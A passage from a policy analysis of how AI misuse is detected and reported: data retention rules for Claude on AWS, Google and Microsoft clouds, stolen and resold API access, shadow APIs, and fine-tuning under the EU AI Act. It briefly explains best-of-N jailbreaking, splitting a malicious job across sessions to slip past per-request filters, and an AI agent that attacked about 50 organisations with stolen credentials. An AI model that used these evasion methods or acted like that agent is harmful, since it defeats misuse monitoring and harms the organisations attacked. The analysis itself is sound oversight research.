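Anthropic's rule would be harder to satisfy. It treats eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk area and requires a qualified person with authority to change the result to "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. A clerk who accepts every result to get through a long queue probably doesn't meet that requirement. The resident must also be told clearly that the decision involved AI. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives the review for decisions wholly in the applicant's favour, so the app could approve her application without a clerk's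 review but could not refuse it without one.

The app maker might cite an exclusion for models that apply a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual. Comparing her income with a threshold would fit that description, but deciding whether a lump sum of back wages counts as regular income looks more like judgement.

Anthropic's earlier rules might not have covered the app at all. In 2025 Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. A firm selling software to a city could have argued that the output was not consumer-facing because only the city's clerks saw it. The current policy covers anyone who uses the model to make such a recommendation.

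Suppose the resident appeals, and the city discovers that the app misread her income. The city complains to the app maker, whose engineers find the badly worded form and four hundred similar refusals, then correct the form. Neither developer's terms require the app maker to report the problem or do anything else. The app maker would have to cooperate if Anthropic asked how the app was being used, but the app's outputs would give Anthropic no reason to ask.

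The city's contract with the app maker determines whether the city hears about the other refusals. The city could have required the app maker to notify both it and the developer of every known error that affected applicants. A second city that bought the app without such a clause might never learn that the form had been wrong.

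## Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds: who keeps and reads the logs

Until June 2026, a company that used Claude through Amazon Bedrock could count on Anthropic never seeing its prompts. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock passed customers' legal reviews and security questionnaires because of that guarantee. Then Anthropic began releasing models that it would normally offer only if someone kept a record of their use. The job of reading those records on Bedrock has since passed from Anthropic to AWS and, in some cases, to the customers themselves.

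### Zero data retention

Some business customers had arranged for nobody to keep a record. Under zero data retention, the company that runs the model discards each prompt and answer once it has returned the answer. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises eligible customers that its staff cannot review their content and that it will not train on it unless the customer opts in. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reason to want zero data retention because it leaves no stored records for hackers to steal.

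Automated filters still check each request and can block one that asks for malware. But a filter that checks one request at a time cannot compare it with earlier ones, and investigators have nothing to read afterwards. If the city asked AWS about the resident's application a week after refusing her, AWS would have no record to look up, though the app maker might if it had kept its own logs.

### The June rule

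On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 goes only to approved partners. In *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered either model. The rule affected organisations with zero retention, but changed nothing for people using the Claude apps, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Anthropic said its employees could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and that a tamper-proof log would record each access.

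On Bedrock, customers could use the new models only after choosing a setting called provider_data_share. AWS warned in its launch post that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary", but Anthropic wrote in its article that the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, cloud security researcher Chris Farris pointed out the conflict and suggested that both statements could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. Either way, customers now had to let Anthropic's staff read flagged exchanges from Bedrock.

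The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised to bring back the cloud versions as quickly as possible.

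The withdrawal began after researchers at Amazon, a cloud host, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government acted after it became aware of their report. Anthropic seems to have been poorly informed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government's letter gave no specifics and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. It did not say whether Amazon had told it first. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. A host that stores none of its customers' traffic can evidently still have something to report, because it can test the model itself.

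### Why Anthropic wanted records

Anthropic argues that some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. The filter fails to block the version that gets through, but a reviewer who saw all the variations together would understand at once what the sender was doing.

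An attacker can also split a job across sessions. One might ask for a network scan, another for a login script, and a third for help sorting files, and each request could pass for ordinary IT work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacking roughly 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic also wants to catch thieves who use a customer's account, which is difficult without a record of normal traffic.

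The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes OpenAI's view that the most serious risks are not always visible in one interaction. I find no serious dispute about this among critics, who mostly object to who holds the records.

Farris concedes that retention may help catch attacks. That is a reason for someone to keep records for a while, but not a reason for the developer to be the one who keeps them. It also has little bearing on failures like the resident's, where the whole mistake is in one exchange.

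### What customers objected to

Anthropic conceded on 12 June that the rule had "real costs" with customers. Farris argued that Bedrock had been valuable because it was neutral between customers and developers. Anthropic had become a sub-processor with access to prompts, so customers would have to amend contracts, update their supplier lists and recheck the legal basis for each use. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports similar complaints from regulated businesses. Many must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff.

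US health privacy law requires a company that handles patient records on a hospital's behalf to have a contract called a business associate agreement. One Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ used Bedrock because they had such an agreement with AWS. They had none with Anthropic, so sending patient records to a model whose developer might read them could have been unlawful.

European customers worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. A German commenter called the new rule a deal breaker. AWS is also an American company, but under zero retention it had no stored prompts to hand over, so the objection is stronger against retention than against Anthropic in particular.

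Farris also criticised the launch, because AWS gave security teams no warning and a single command could change the setting for a whole account. At the benefits app's maker, an engineer with the right key could have let Anthropic's reviewers see applicants' incomes before anyone else at the firm or the city knew this was possible.

### AWS takes over the reading

On 1 September Anthropic announced a longer-term solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers would store the records themselves. It was not ready yet, and in the meantime Bedrock moved to a setting called aws_review, which AWS described in its launch post for Fable 5.1. Under this setting, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, Amazon staff may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them.

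This addressed much of the June criticism. The commenter with health data would probably need no new agreement with Anthropic if the existing one with AWS covered human review. It helped the German commenter less, because an American company would still store the data.

Bedrock has four retention modes, which AWS ranks from strictest to most permissive:

| Mode | What AWS may keep | Who may read it | Is Fable 5.2 available? |
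|---|---|---|---|
| none | Nothing | Nobody | Only to customers approved for zero retention |
| default | Whatever the model's own policy requires | AWS, for abuse prevention | No |
| aws_review | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, if the model requires review | AWS | Yes |
| provider_data_share | The same as aws_review | AWS | Yes |

The last mode is left over from June. A customer that never changed its June setting has still given permission for sharing, but AWS says it doesn't share content with developers today, whatever the setting.

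A customer can set a mode for its whole account in one of AWS's regions, or for a single project. Either can also be left on "inherit", which defers to the next level up. Suppose the app maker has set its account to "none" and left its benefits project on "inherit". When the app calls Fable 5.2, the following happens:

1. Bedrock checks the project, finds "inherit" and moves up to the account.
2. The account is set to "none", so that becomes the effective mode.
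3. Fable 5.2 requires at least aws_review, which ranks above "none", so Bedrock refuses the request and returns an error.

If the app maker changes the project to aws_review, the model becomes available there, while the app maker's other projects stay on "none". The mode sets the most retention a customer will allow, and each model's policy determines what AWS keeps. The policy for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, permits zero retention, so AWS stores none of that model's traffic even in a project set to aws_review.

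### The terms for Fable 5.2

Anthropic applies its retention rule to what it calls Covered Models, and added Fable 5.2 to the list on 9 November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that, by default, logs are kept for at least 30 days on every platform, then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires longer. AWS gives the period as "up to 30 days". AWS's documents also differ on what its staff may read. The retention page allows review of any request to these models, while an early November version of the abuse detection page, which covered Fable 5 and 5.1, limited human review to traffic that a classifier had flagged.

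Eligible customers can avoid the default in two ways. The temporary option is zero retention, which Anthropic offers for a customer's "own internal business applications" until the new safeguards are ready. AWS's early November page gave an end date of 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's page extends the offer to Fable 5.2 without giving an end date. In October AWS referred customers who wanted zero retention to Anthropic, but by late November it told them to ask AWS.

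The lasting option is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which reached public beta in November. Customers store their prompts and outputs in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create an alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations.

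On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs these safeguards and the data stays within its environment. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand their* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres through AWS, which could soon put them even further from the developer.

### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

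According to Anthropic's June article, data retention on Google's cloud works much like it does on Bedrock. Customers must switch retention on, and the data stays in their Google environment. The article does not say whether Google's staff or Anthropic's would review a flagged conversation there.

On Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention for each Azure subscription, the unit Microsoft uses to manage and bill its cloud services. A company with zero retention has to open a separate subscription for the Covered Models. In that article, Anthropic promises that data stays with Amazon or Google when customers use their clouds, but it makes no such promise for Microsoft. In late November, Microsoft customers were still waiting for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

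AWS also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which is easy to confuse with Bedrock. On this platform, Anthropic handles retained data under the same controls as for its direct customers. By default, Anthropic could read flagged conversations from an app that uses the platform but not from one that uses Bedrock, though both app makers could say they "use Claude through Amazon".

OpenAI announced its own approach on 19 August, two weeks before Anthropic's. It kept zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says it was testing with early customers. The system also looks for patterns across related interactions, using encrypted storage that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert and may share the content with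 OpenAI. Otherwise OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in zero data retention for its AI* (2026). (Images flagged as possible child abuse material are an exception.)

When a customer uses OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock instead, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags and does not share it with OpenAI.

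### Whether the developer ever learns

These arrangements put different people in a position to report misuse:

| Arrangement | Who can read a flagged exchange | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic, by default | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The exchange itself |
| Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, by default | AWS reviewers | No prompts or outputs; anything else is unstated |
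| Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's staff | No prompts or outputs; anything else is unstated |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer's staff | Category and severity, plus any content the customer shares |

Under the Bedrock default, AWS may respond to what it finds by emailing the customer to ask how it is using the service, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. AWS doesn't commit to telling Anthropic on either its retention page or its abuse detection page. The two companies may have privately agreed that it will, since it would be odd for Anthropic to insist on human review without wanting to hear the results, but this is a guess.

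Anthropic says that flags under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". In the announcement, it does not say whether the customer must report a confirmed case to anyone, or whether Anthropic receives even a count of alerts. It does say that its enforcement systems still apply to customers on temporary zero retention, and that it may withdraw that option in response to misuse. Anthropic therefore presumably expects to learn of some misuse, though perhaps only what its real-time filters catch.

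Sending the alert to the customer makes sense for several reasons. A bank's security team can find out within minutes whether an engineer probing a server had permission, while an outsider might take days. The team also has a strong reason to act if a thief is using the bank's account, but less reason to tell Anthropic, particularly if the culprit is an employee.

If customers keep confirmed cases to themselves, Anthropic loses some of the benefit it wanted from the records. In June it said that retention let it research and mitigate jailbreaks, which is difficult without seeing them. It also argued that detection requires comparing traffic across accounts. An attacker who had stolen keys from three companies would leave part of the pattern in each company's storage, and the announcement does not explain whether anyone would combine the parts. On 30 June Anthropic promised to notify the US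 government of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns that it identified, but it can't report a pattern that only its customers have seen.

OpenAI's design loses less information. OpenAI couldn't learn how an attack worked from a category and a severity, but it would know which customer to call. If several customers had severe cybersecurity alerts in the same week, OpenAI could ask all of them about it. Anthropic could get most of this benefit by collecting the same two facts, with little loss of confidentiality, since a Safety Case already leaves out prompts and responses.

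### The benefits app on Bedrock

If the benefits app runs on Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no record of the resident's application. If it runs on Fable 5.2 under the default terms, AWS keeps her income and rent details for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them. The app maker should tell the city this, since the city might otherwise assume that only its own clerks see applications. If the app maker has allowed requests to cross regions, a city in Europe would also want to know that AWS stores the records in whichever region processed the request.

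The extra record would probably not expose the error. AWS's reviewers are looking for abuse, and a pensioner's or tenant's income form doesn't resemble it. If the resident took six weeks to appeal, AWS would normally have deleted the exchange by then.

The app maker might prefer zero retention but may not qualify for the temporary offer, because an app sold to a city is not clearly the maker's own internal business application. Anthropic lets the makers of certain products extend zero retention to their business customers under agreed terms, so the app maker could try to negotiate that.

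Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would help more, though mostly as a side effect of keeping prompts and outputs in the app maker's own storage. Once the city complained about the lump sum, engineers could search those records for other applicants with back wages and might find many of the four hundred, provided the records had been kept long enough. Ordinary logging would work just as well. The automated monitoring would still not flag the refusals, because it looks for attacks and stolen credentials.

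It might catch someone who stole the app maker's key and used it to attack another company. The app maker would receive the Safety Case, check its own storage and cancel the key. Anthropic's standard terms require customers to report a hacked account, so the app maker would probably have to tell Anthropic about the theft, although it is unclear whether that requirement covers a key issued by AWS.

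## Resold and stolen access: when the account holder is not the user

The cloud host can't distinguish a thief using the benefits app's key from the app's maker, because the key identifies the paying customer, not the person typing. Lawful resale also hides the user, though with everyone's consent, because a reseller submits its customers' requests under its own name. In both cases, the developer can identify the account holder, who didn't write the requests.

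### One account, thousands of users

Suppose a routing service has ten thousand customers and sends each request to whichever model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google suits it best. To each developer, all the service's requests appear to come from one account. The developer's classifiers can still flag a request that asks for malware, but the developer can't tell which user sent it unless the service passes on a code for each user, as Vercel's can.

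The service knows which customer sent each request, how that customer pays and which model answered. If someone splits a suspicious job among three developers' models, only the service handles all three parts, so it is in the best position to notice. It can review past requests only if it stores the text. When the customer is an app maker, the service may not know which of the app's users sent a request.

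Some services let a customer supply a key from its own account with the developer. The developer then sees that customer's account and can act against it directly.

Resale requires approval from OpenAI or Anthropic, so each company should at least know which of its accounts carry requests from people other than the account holder. An approved reseller may also have privately agreed to report misuse, which the standard terms don't require.

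### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft alleges that a network it calls Storm-2139 sold access to AI services through other people's accounts. The account holders were customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which hosts OpenAI's models. They had left their keys exposed on public websites. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three groups: creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made images with them. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented.

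The case developed over ten months:

- In July 2024 Microsoft's AI incident team found that someone was making such images with a customer's stolen key. The team cancelled the key, then saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board.
- In December Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website that the network relied on.
- In January 2025 the court unsealed the filings and Microsoft made its first public statement, Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*.
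- In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.
- In May it published a longer account of the investigation.

In its May account, Microsoft credits its own staff with the discovery and does not mention a report from the customer. That is plausible, because the customer's software never handled the thief's requests. The customer's most likely clue would have been an unexpected bill. Yet under the standard customer agreement, quoted in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), customers control access to the service and are responsible for any use that breaks the terms.

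Microsoft helped the affected customers improve their security, told known victims about the images and the lawsuit, and began referring other suspects to law enforcement. It withheld the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts to protect the people pictured and stop the material from spreading. The public heard nothing for about six months. Some of that delay probably helped, since the website's operators could have moved the site if they had expected a seizure.

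Less is known about what other AI companies were told. According to the complaint, some defendants also had tools for using Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services. Microsoft's three public statements don't mention warning those companies or telling OpenAI, whose DALL·E model was among the targets, though Microsoft may have done both privately. The statements also don't give the number of customers whose keys the network used. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers described one service with more than 3,500 users, but the sender was trying to incriminate others, so the figure could be wrong.

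Microsoft attaches data about origin to images made with its AI, which let the investigators trace many of the images back to its service. Text from a stolen account usually carries no such data.

Illicit resale has since become a problem for victims of cyberattacks as well. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as attributing attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The quoted passage does not separate open models from resold access, but they leave different records. An attacker who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no record with a developer. If he buys access to a commercial model from an illegal reseller,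 a developer or cloud host processes every request and may have flagged a few under the account owner's name. The organisation he attacks can report the break-in to the NCSC but is unlikely to know which account he used, so someone would have to match its report to the provider's records.

### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Some unofficial resellers serve people whom the developer turns away. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct access to its API in China, Russia or Iran. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access with credentials they issue themselves, get around the developer's regional limits and don't disclose where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter, a routing service that discloses its routes. (OpenRouter also publishes a ranking of models by usage, which helped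 the researchers choose models to test.)

The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. By searching GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the same web addresses, they eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

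Zhang and colleagues then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, for a total of 24 tests. They sent each model a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers most resembled a model other than the one ordered. In three more, the right model was the closest match, but the resemblance was unusually weak.

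| Model ordered | Closest match, service A | Closest match, service E | Closest match, service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As ordered | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As ordered |
| GPT-5-mini | As ordered | As ordered | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As ordered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered |
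| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | As ordered | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As ordered | DeepSeek-Chat |

Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to small open-weight models (Qwen, GLM and Gemma), which are much cheaper to run than GPT-5. Another four pointed to a newer or larger model than the one ordered, so cheating seems an unlikely explanation for them. The service may have stopped offering the old model, or the test may have confused two closely related models.

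Error in the method probably doesn't explain most of the mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tried fingerprinting on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged a correctly labeled endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 correctly labeled endpoints would produce about one false alarm. But the results don't show that anyone intended to deceive, and they cover only three of the 17 services.

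All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each scored about 37% on questions from a US medical licensing exam. The model scored 83.82% through Google's own API. The similar drops suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier further up the chain, but Zhang and colleagues could not identify one.

Substituting one model for another could make incident reports wrong, as well as research. Suppose an app maker buys "GPT-5" from a shadow API and the app gives a patient dangerous advice. The app maker might in good faith report a failure of GPT-5 when GLM-4-9B had written the answer. OpenAI would have no record of the request and could not reproduce the failure, and GLM-4-9B's developer would never hear of it. A tester could also wrongly clear a model, because the shadow versions sometimes gave more harmful answers than the official ones and sometimes less harmful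 ones.

### Use of American models in China

Developers' figures on where people use their models may have a similar weakness. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents. They show that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) has spread in China from academic experiments to mainstream industry.

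In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

A Chinese team could reach an American model through an overseas account, a cloud host or a reseller. If a developer sorted its usage by the account holder's country, it might attribute all of that activity to Singapore or California. The evidence in this case came from researchers' and companies' own writing, and it doesn't settle how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar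 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Checking who the customer is

Companies that sell model access make some identity checks. According to its complaint, Microsoft requires Azure users to give an accurate name, location and contact details, and it limits the OpenAI service to customers who meet its criteria. Developers' own checks are lighter. Most of the developers PIRG tested asked for little at sign-up, and Anthropic doesn't verify the customer profiles that resellers register.

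Storm-2139 used keys stolen from customers who had already passed Azure's sign-up checks, so stricter checks would not have stopped it. A change in an account's behaviour is a better sign of theft. Azure's abuse monitoring tracks such signs, including how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Some customers with confidential data can apply for modified monitoring, which protects their records but may also make a theft harder to spot.

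### The 2024 cloud proposal

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for a different group of companies, those that rent out servers, storage and other basic computing. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American cloud firms and their foreign resellers would generally have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services to train large AI models. Commerce could also grant exemptions, or restrict customers from certain countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compared the checks to "know your customer" rules in other industries.

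A cloud firm would have to report when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness, so a firm could not avoid the duty by deliberately not checking.

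These would have been usage reports about one risky activity, made before anyone was harmed. They would have been less useful against the resale of models, because the proposal dealt with the sale of computing and probably would not have covered a shadow API, which sells a model's answers.

The proposal seems to have stalled. Its requirement to report AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since.

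It has used export controls instead. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre can hardly comply without finding out who owns its customers, so the rule introduces a narrower identity check.

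### Privacy and cost

Rules for foreign customers would affect Americans too, because a cloud firm can't know that a customer is foreign until it asks. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* warned that ordinary users of cloud services would be asked for more information, and that resellers would have to collect and report it.

The cost would fall hardest on small firms. A host with three hundred customers needs procedures, trained staff and secure records much as a large host does, but has less revenue to pay for them. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade group that filed *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on the proposal, are small and medium-sized businesses.

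The privacy objection to identity checks is stronger for model access than for large training runs. Few customers rent enough computing power to train a large model, and an identity check adds little to what those customers already spend. A reseller of model access may have thousands of customers who each spend a few dollars. Requiring it to keep a copy of every customer's passport would give hackers something new to steal. Some customers, such as journalists working under hostile governments, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Strict checks might also push researchers in restricted countries towards shadow APIs, where nobody can confirm which model they are using.

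A lighter rule would probably achieve more. Resellers could keep whatever identity details they already hold, send the developer a stable code for each customer, and identify a customer only when there was evidence of serious misuse. The developer could then single out an abuser without learning every customer's name. This would work only if resellers cooperated, and the sellers in Storm-2139 would not have cooperated.

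## Fine-tuned and downloaded models

When a reseller sells a commercial model, its customers' requests still reach servers run by the developer or a cloud host, even if neither knows who wrote them. When a developer lets people download its model, it can't see requests to the downloaded copies and may not know which companies use them.

The maker of the benefits app might fine-tune a model on 200,000 of the city's past decisions so that the app follows local practice more closely. It could pay a developer to host the training, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and do the training itself.

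### Hosted and downloaded fine-tuning

With hosted fine-tuning, the app maker uploads training data, and the developer trains the new model and then runs it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual pricing as one fee for training and another for later use. Because training and use both happen on its servers, the developer can inspect the training data, test the new model and monitor later requests, unless it has agreed not to keep them. If the training happens at a cloud host, the host can do these things instead.

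Testing is worthwhile because fine-tuning can cause unintended damage. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safeguards. A developer's standard safety tests might catch that, but they would probably miss the lump-sum error. If the city's clerks had for years wrongly refused people with back wages, the model would learn to do the same from training records that each looked like an ordinary refusal.

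Developers of open-weight models, which app makers can download, cannot monitor how people use them, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source, according to Tse and colleagues. A company that runs its own model can replace it for every user overnight, but a corrected open-weight model helps only the people who install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can easily disable any safety tools released with a model, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards.

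Downloading has a real advantage for the resident, though. If the city ran the model on its own computers, her income and rent details would never leave the building. (Many companies instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm, which handles their requests much as AWS does.)

### How a flaw spreads

A bias in a base model can survive further training, so products from unrelated companies may all make the same mistake. Flaws in a model's file are easier to trace than flaws in its behaviour. Many models come in pickle, a format for saving Python data that can also contain instructions, so a computer that loads such a file may run a stranger's code.

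Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed flawed models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, into other people's software. One of them judges whether a piece of text is positive or negative, and has more than 655,000 downloads. A security scanner flagged it because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. It spread in several ways:

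- Other people fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which switched to a safer file format.
- Programmers referred to it in 449 projects on GitHub.
- Five projects distributed ready-to-run software that included it.
- It appeared in 82 public apps on Hugging Face.

The scanner's warning stayed with the original model. A programmer who copied the model's name from someone else's code might never see it.

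For the full study, Nguyen and colleagues examined 16,977 models flagged by January 2026 in a database run by the security company Protect AI. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned versions, and looked for the models in apps hosted on Hugging Face.

| Where flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
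| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

These figures measure exposure, and Nguyen and colleagues did not confirm that anyone had exploited a flaw. Programmers use the most frequently mentioned model mainly for automated tests. But the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs.

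Nguyen and colleagues found stronger evidence when they looked more closely at 1,156 Python files. In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the conditions for that model's flaw. In 261 of them, the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check on where the model came from or whether anyone had tampered with it.

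### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the EU AI Act, a company that changes a general-purpose model enough becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

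The Commission counts computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For many language models, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens. If the app maker downloaded that model, and each of its 200,000 decisions ran to 1,000 tokens, the calculation would go like this:

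1. Training the original took 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. A third of that is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. Going through the decisions three times means training on 600 million tokens.
4. The fine-tuning therefore takes 6 × 1.7 billion × 600 million, or about 6.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The app maker would need 20,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold. The model has the same number of parameters before and after fine-tuning, so the difference in computing depends only on the amount of training data. The app maker would have to train on 12 trillion tokens, or four billion benefit decisions with three passes over each.

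If a fine-tuner neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed threshold: a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The app maker would fall short of the lower threshold by a factor of about 5,400.

The European Commission accepts that few fine-tuners currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Even a fine-tuner that met the test would usually only have to document its changes, describe its new training data and follow copyright rules. It would also have to report serious incidents if the model had systemic risk.

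The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become. A fine-tuning run thousands of times too small to meet the one-third test can still remove a model's safeguards. The Commission could in principle still treat whoever did this as a provider, because the test is only an indication of whether the model changed significantly. For hosted fine-tuning, the Commission may also consider who controls the model's parameters. This is often the developer, which might then remain the provider.

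Separate rules for high-risk systems apply to the benefits app whichever model it uses. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and that retraining counts as a substantial modification if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system. A city that retrained the app on its own initiative could therefore take over the app maker's legal duties.

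### What open-weight licences ask for

For most fine-tuners, the model's licence is the most likely source of any duty to report to its developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy. About 61% used permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people do almost anything with the model.

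Meta makes its use policy part of the licence for its Llama models. In the policy for Llama 3.3, Meta asks people to report violations, bugs and risky outputs, and lists web pages and an email address for doing so. Meta also forbids users to hide known dangers of their systems from end users. An app maker that knew about the lump-sum error and didn't tell applicants would arguably break that rule. Warning applicants but not Meta would not break a rule, because Meta only requests reports.

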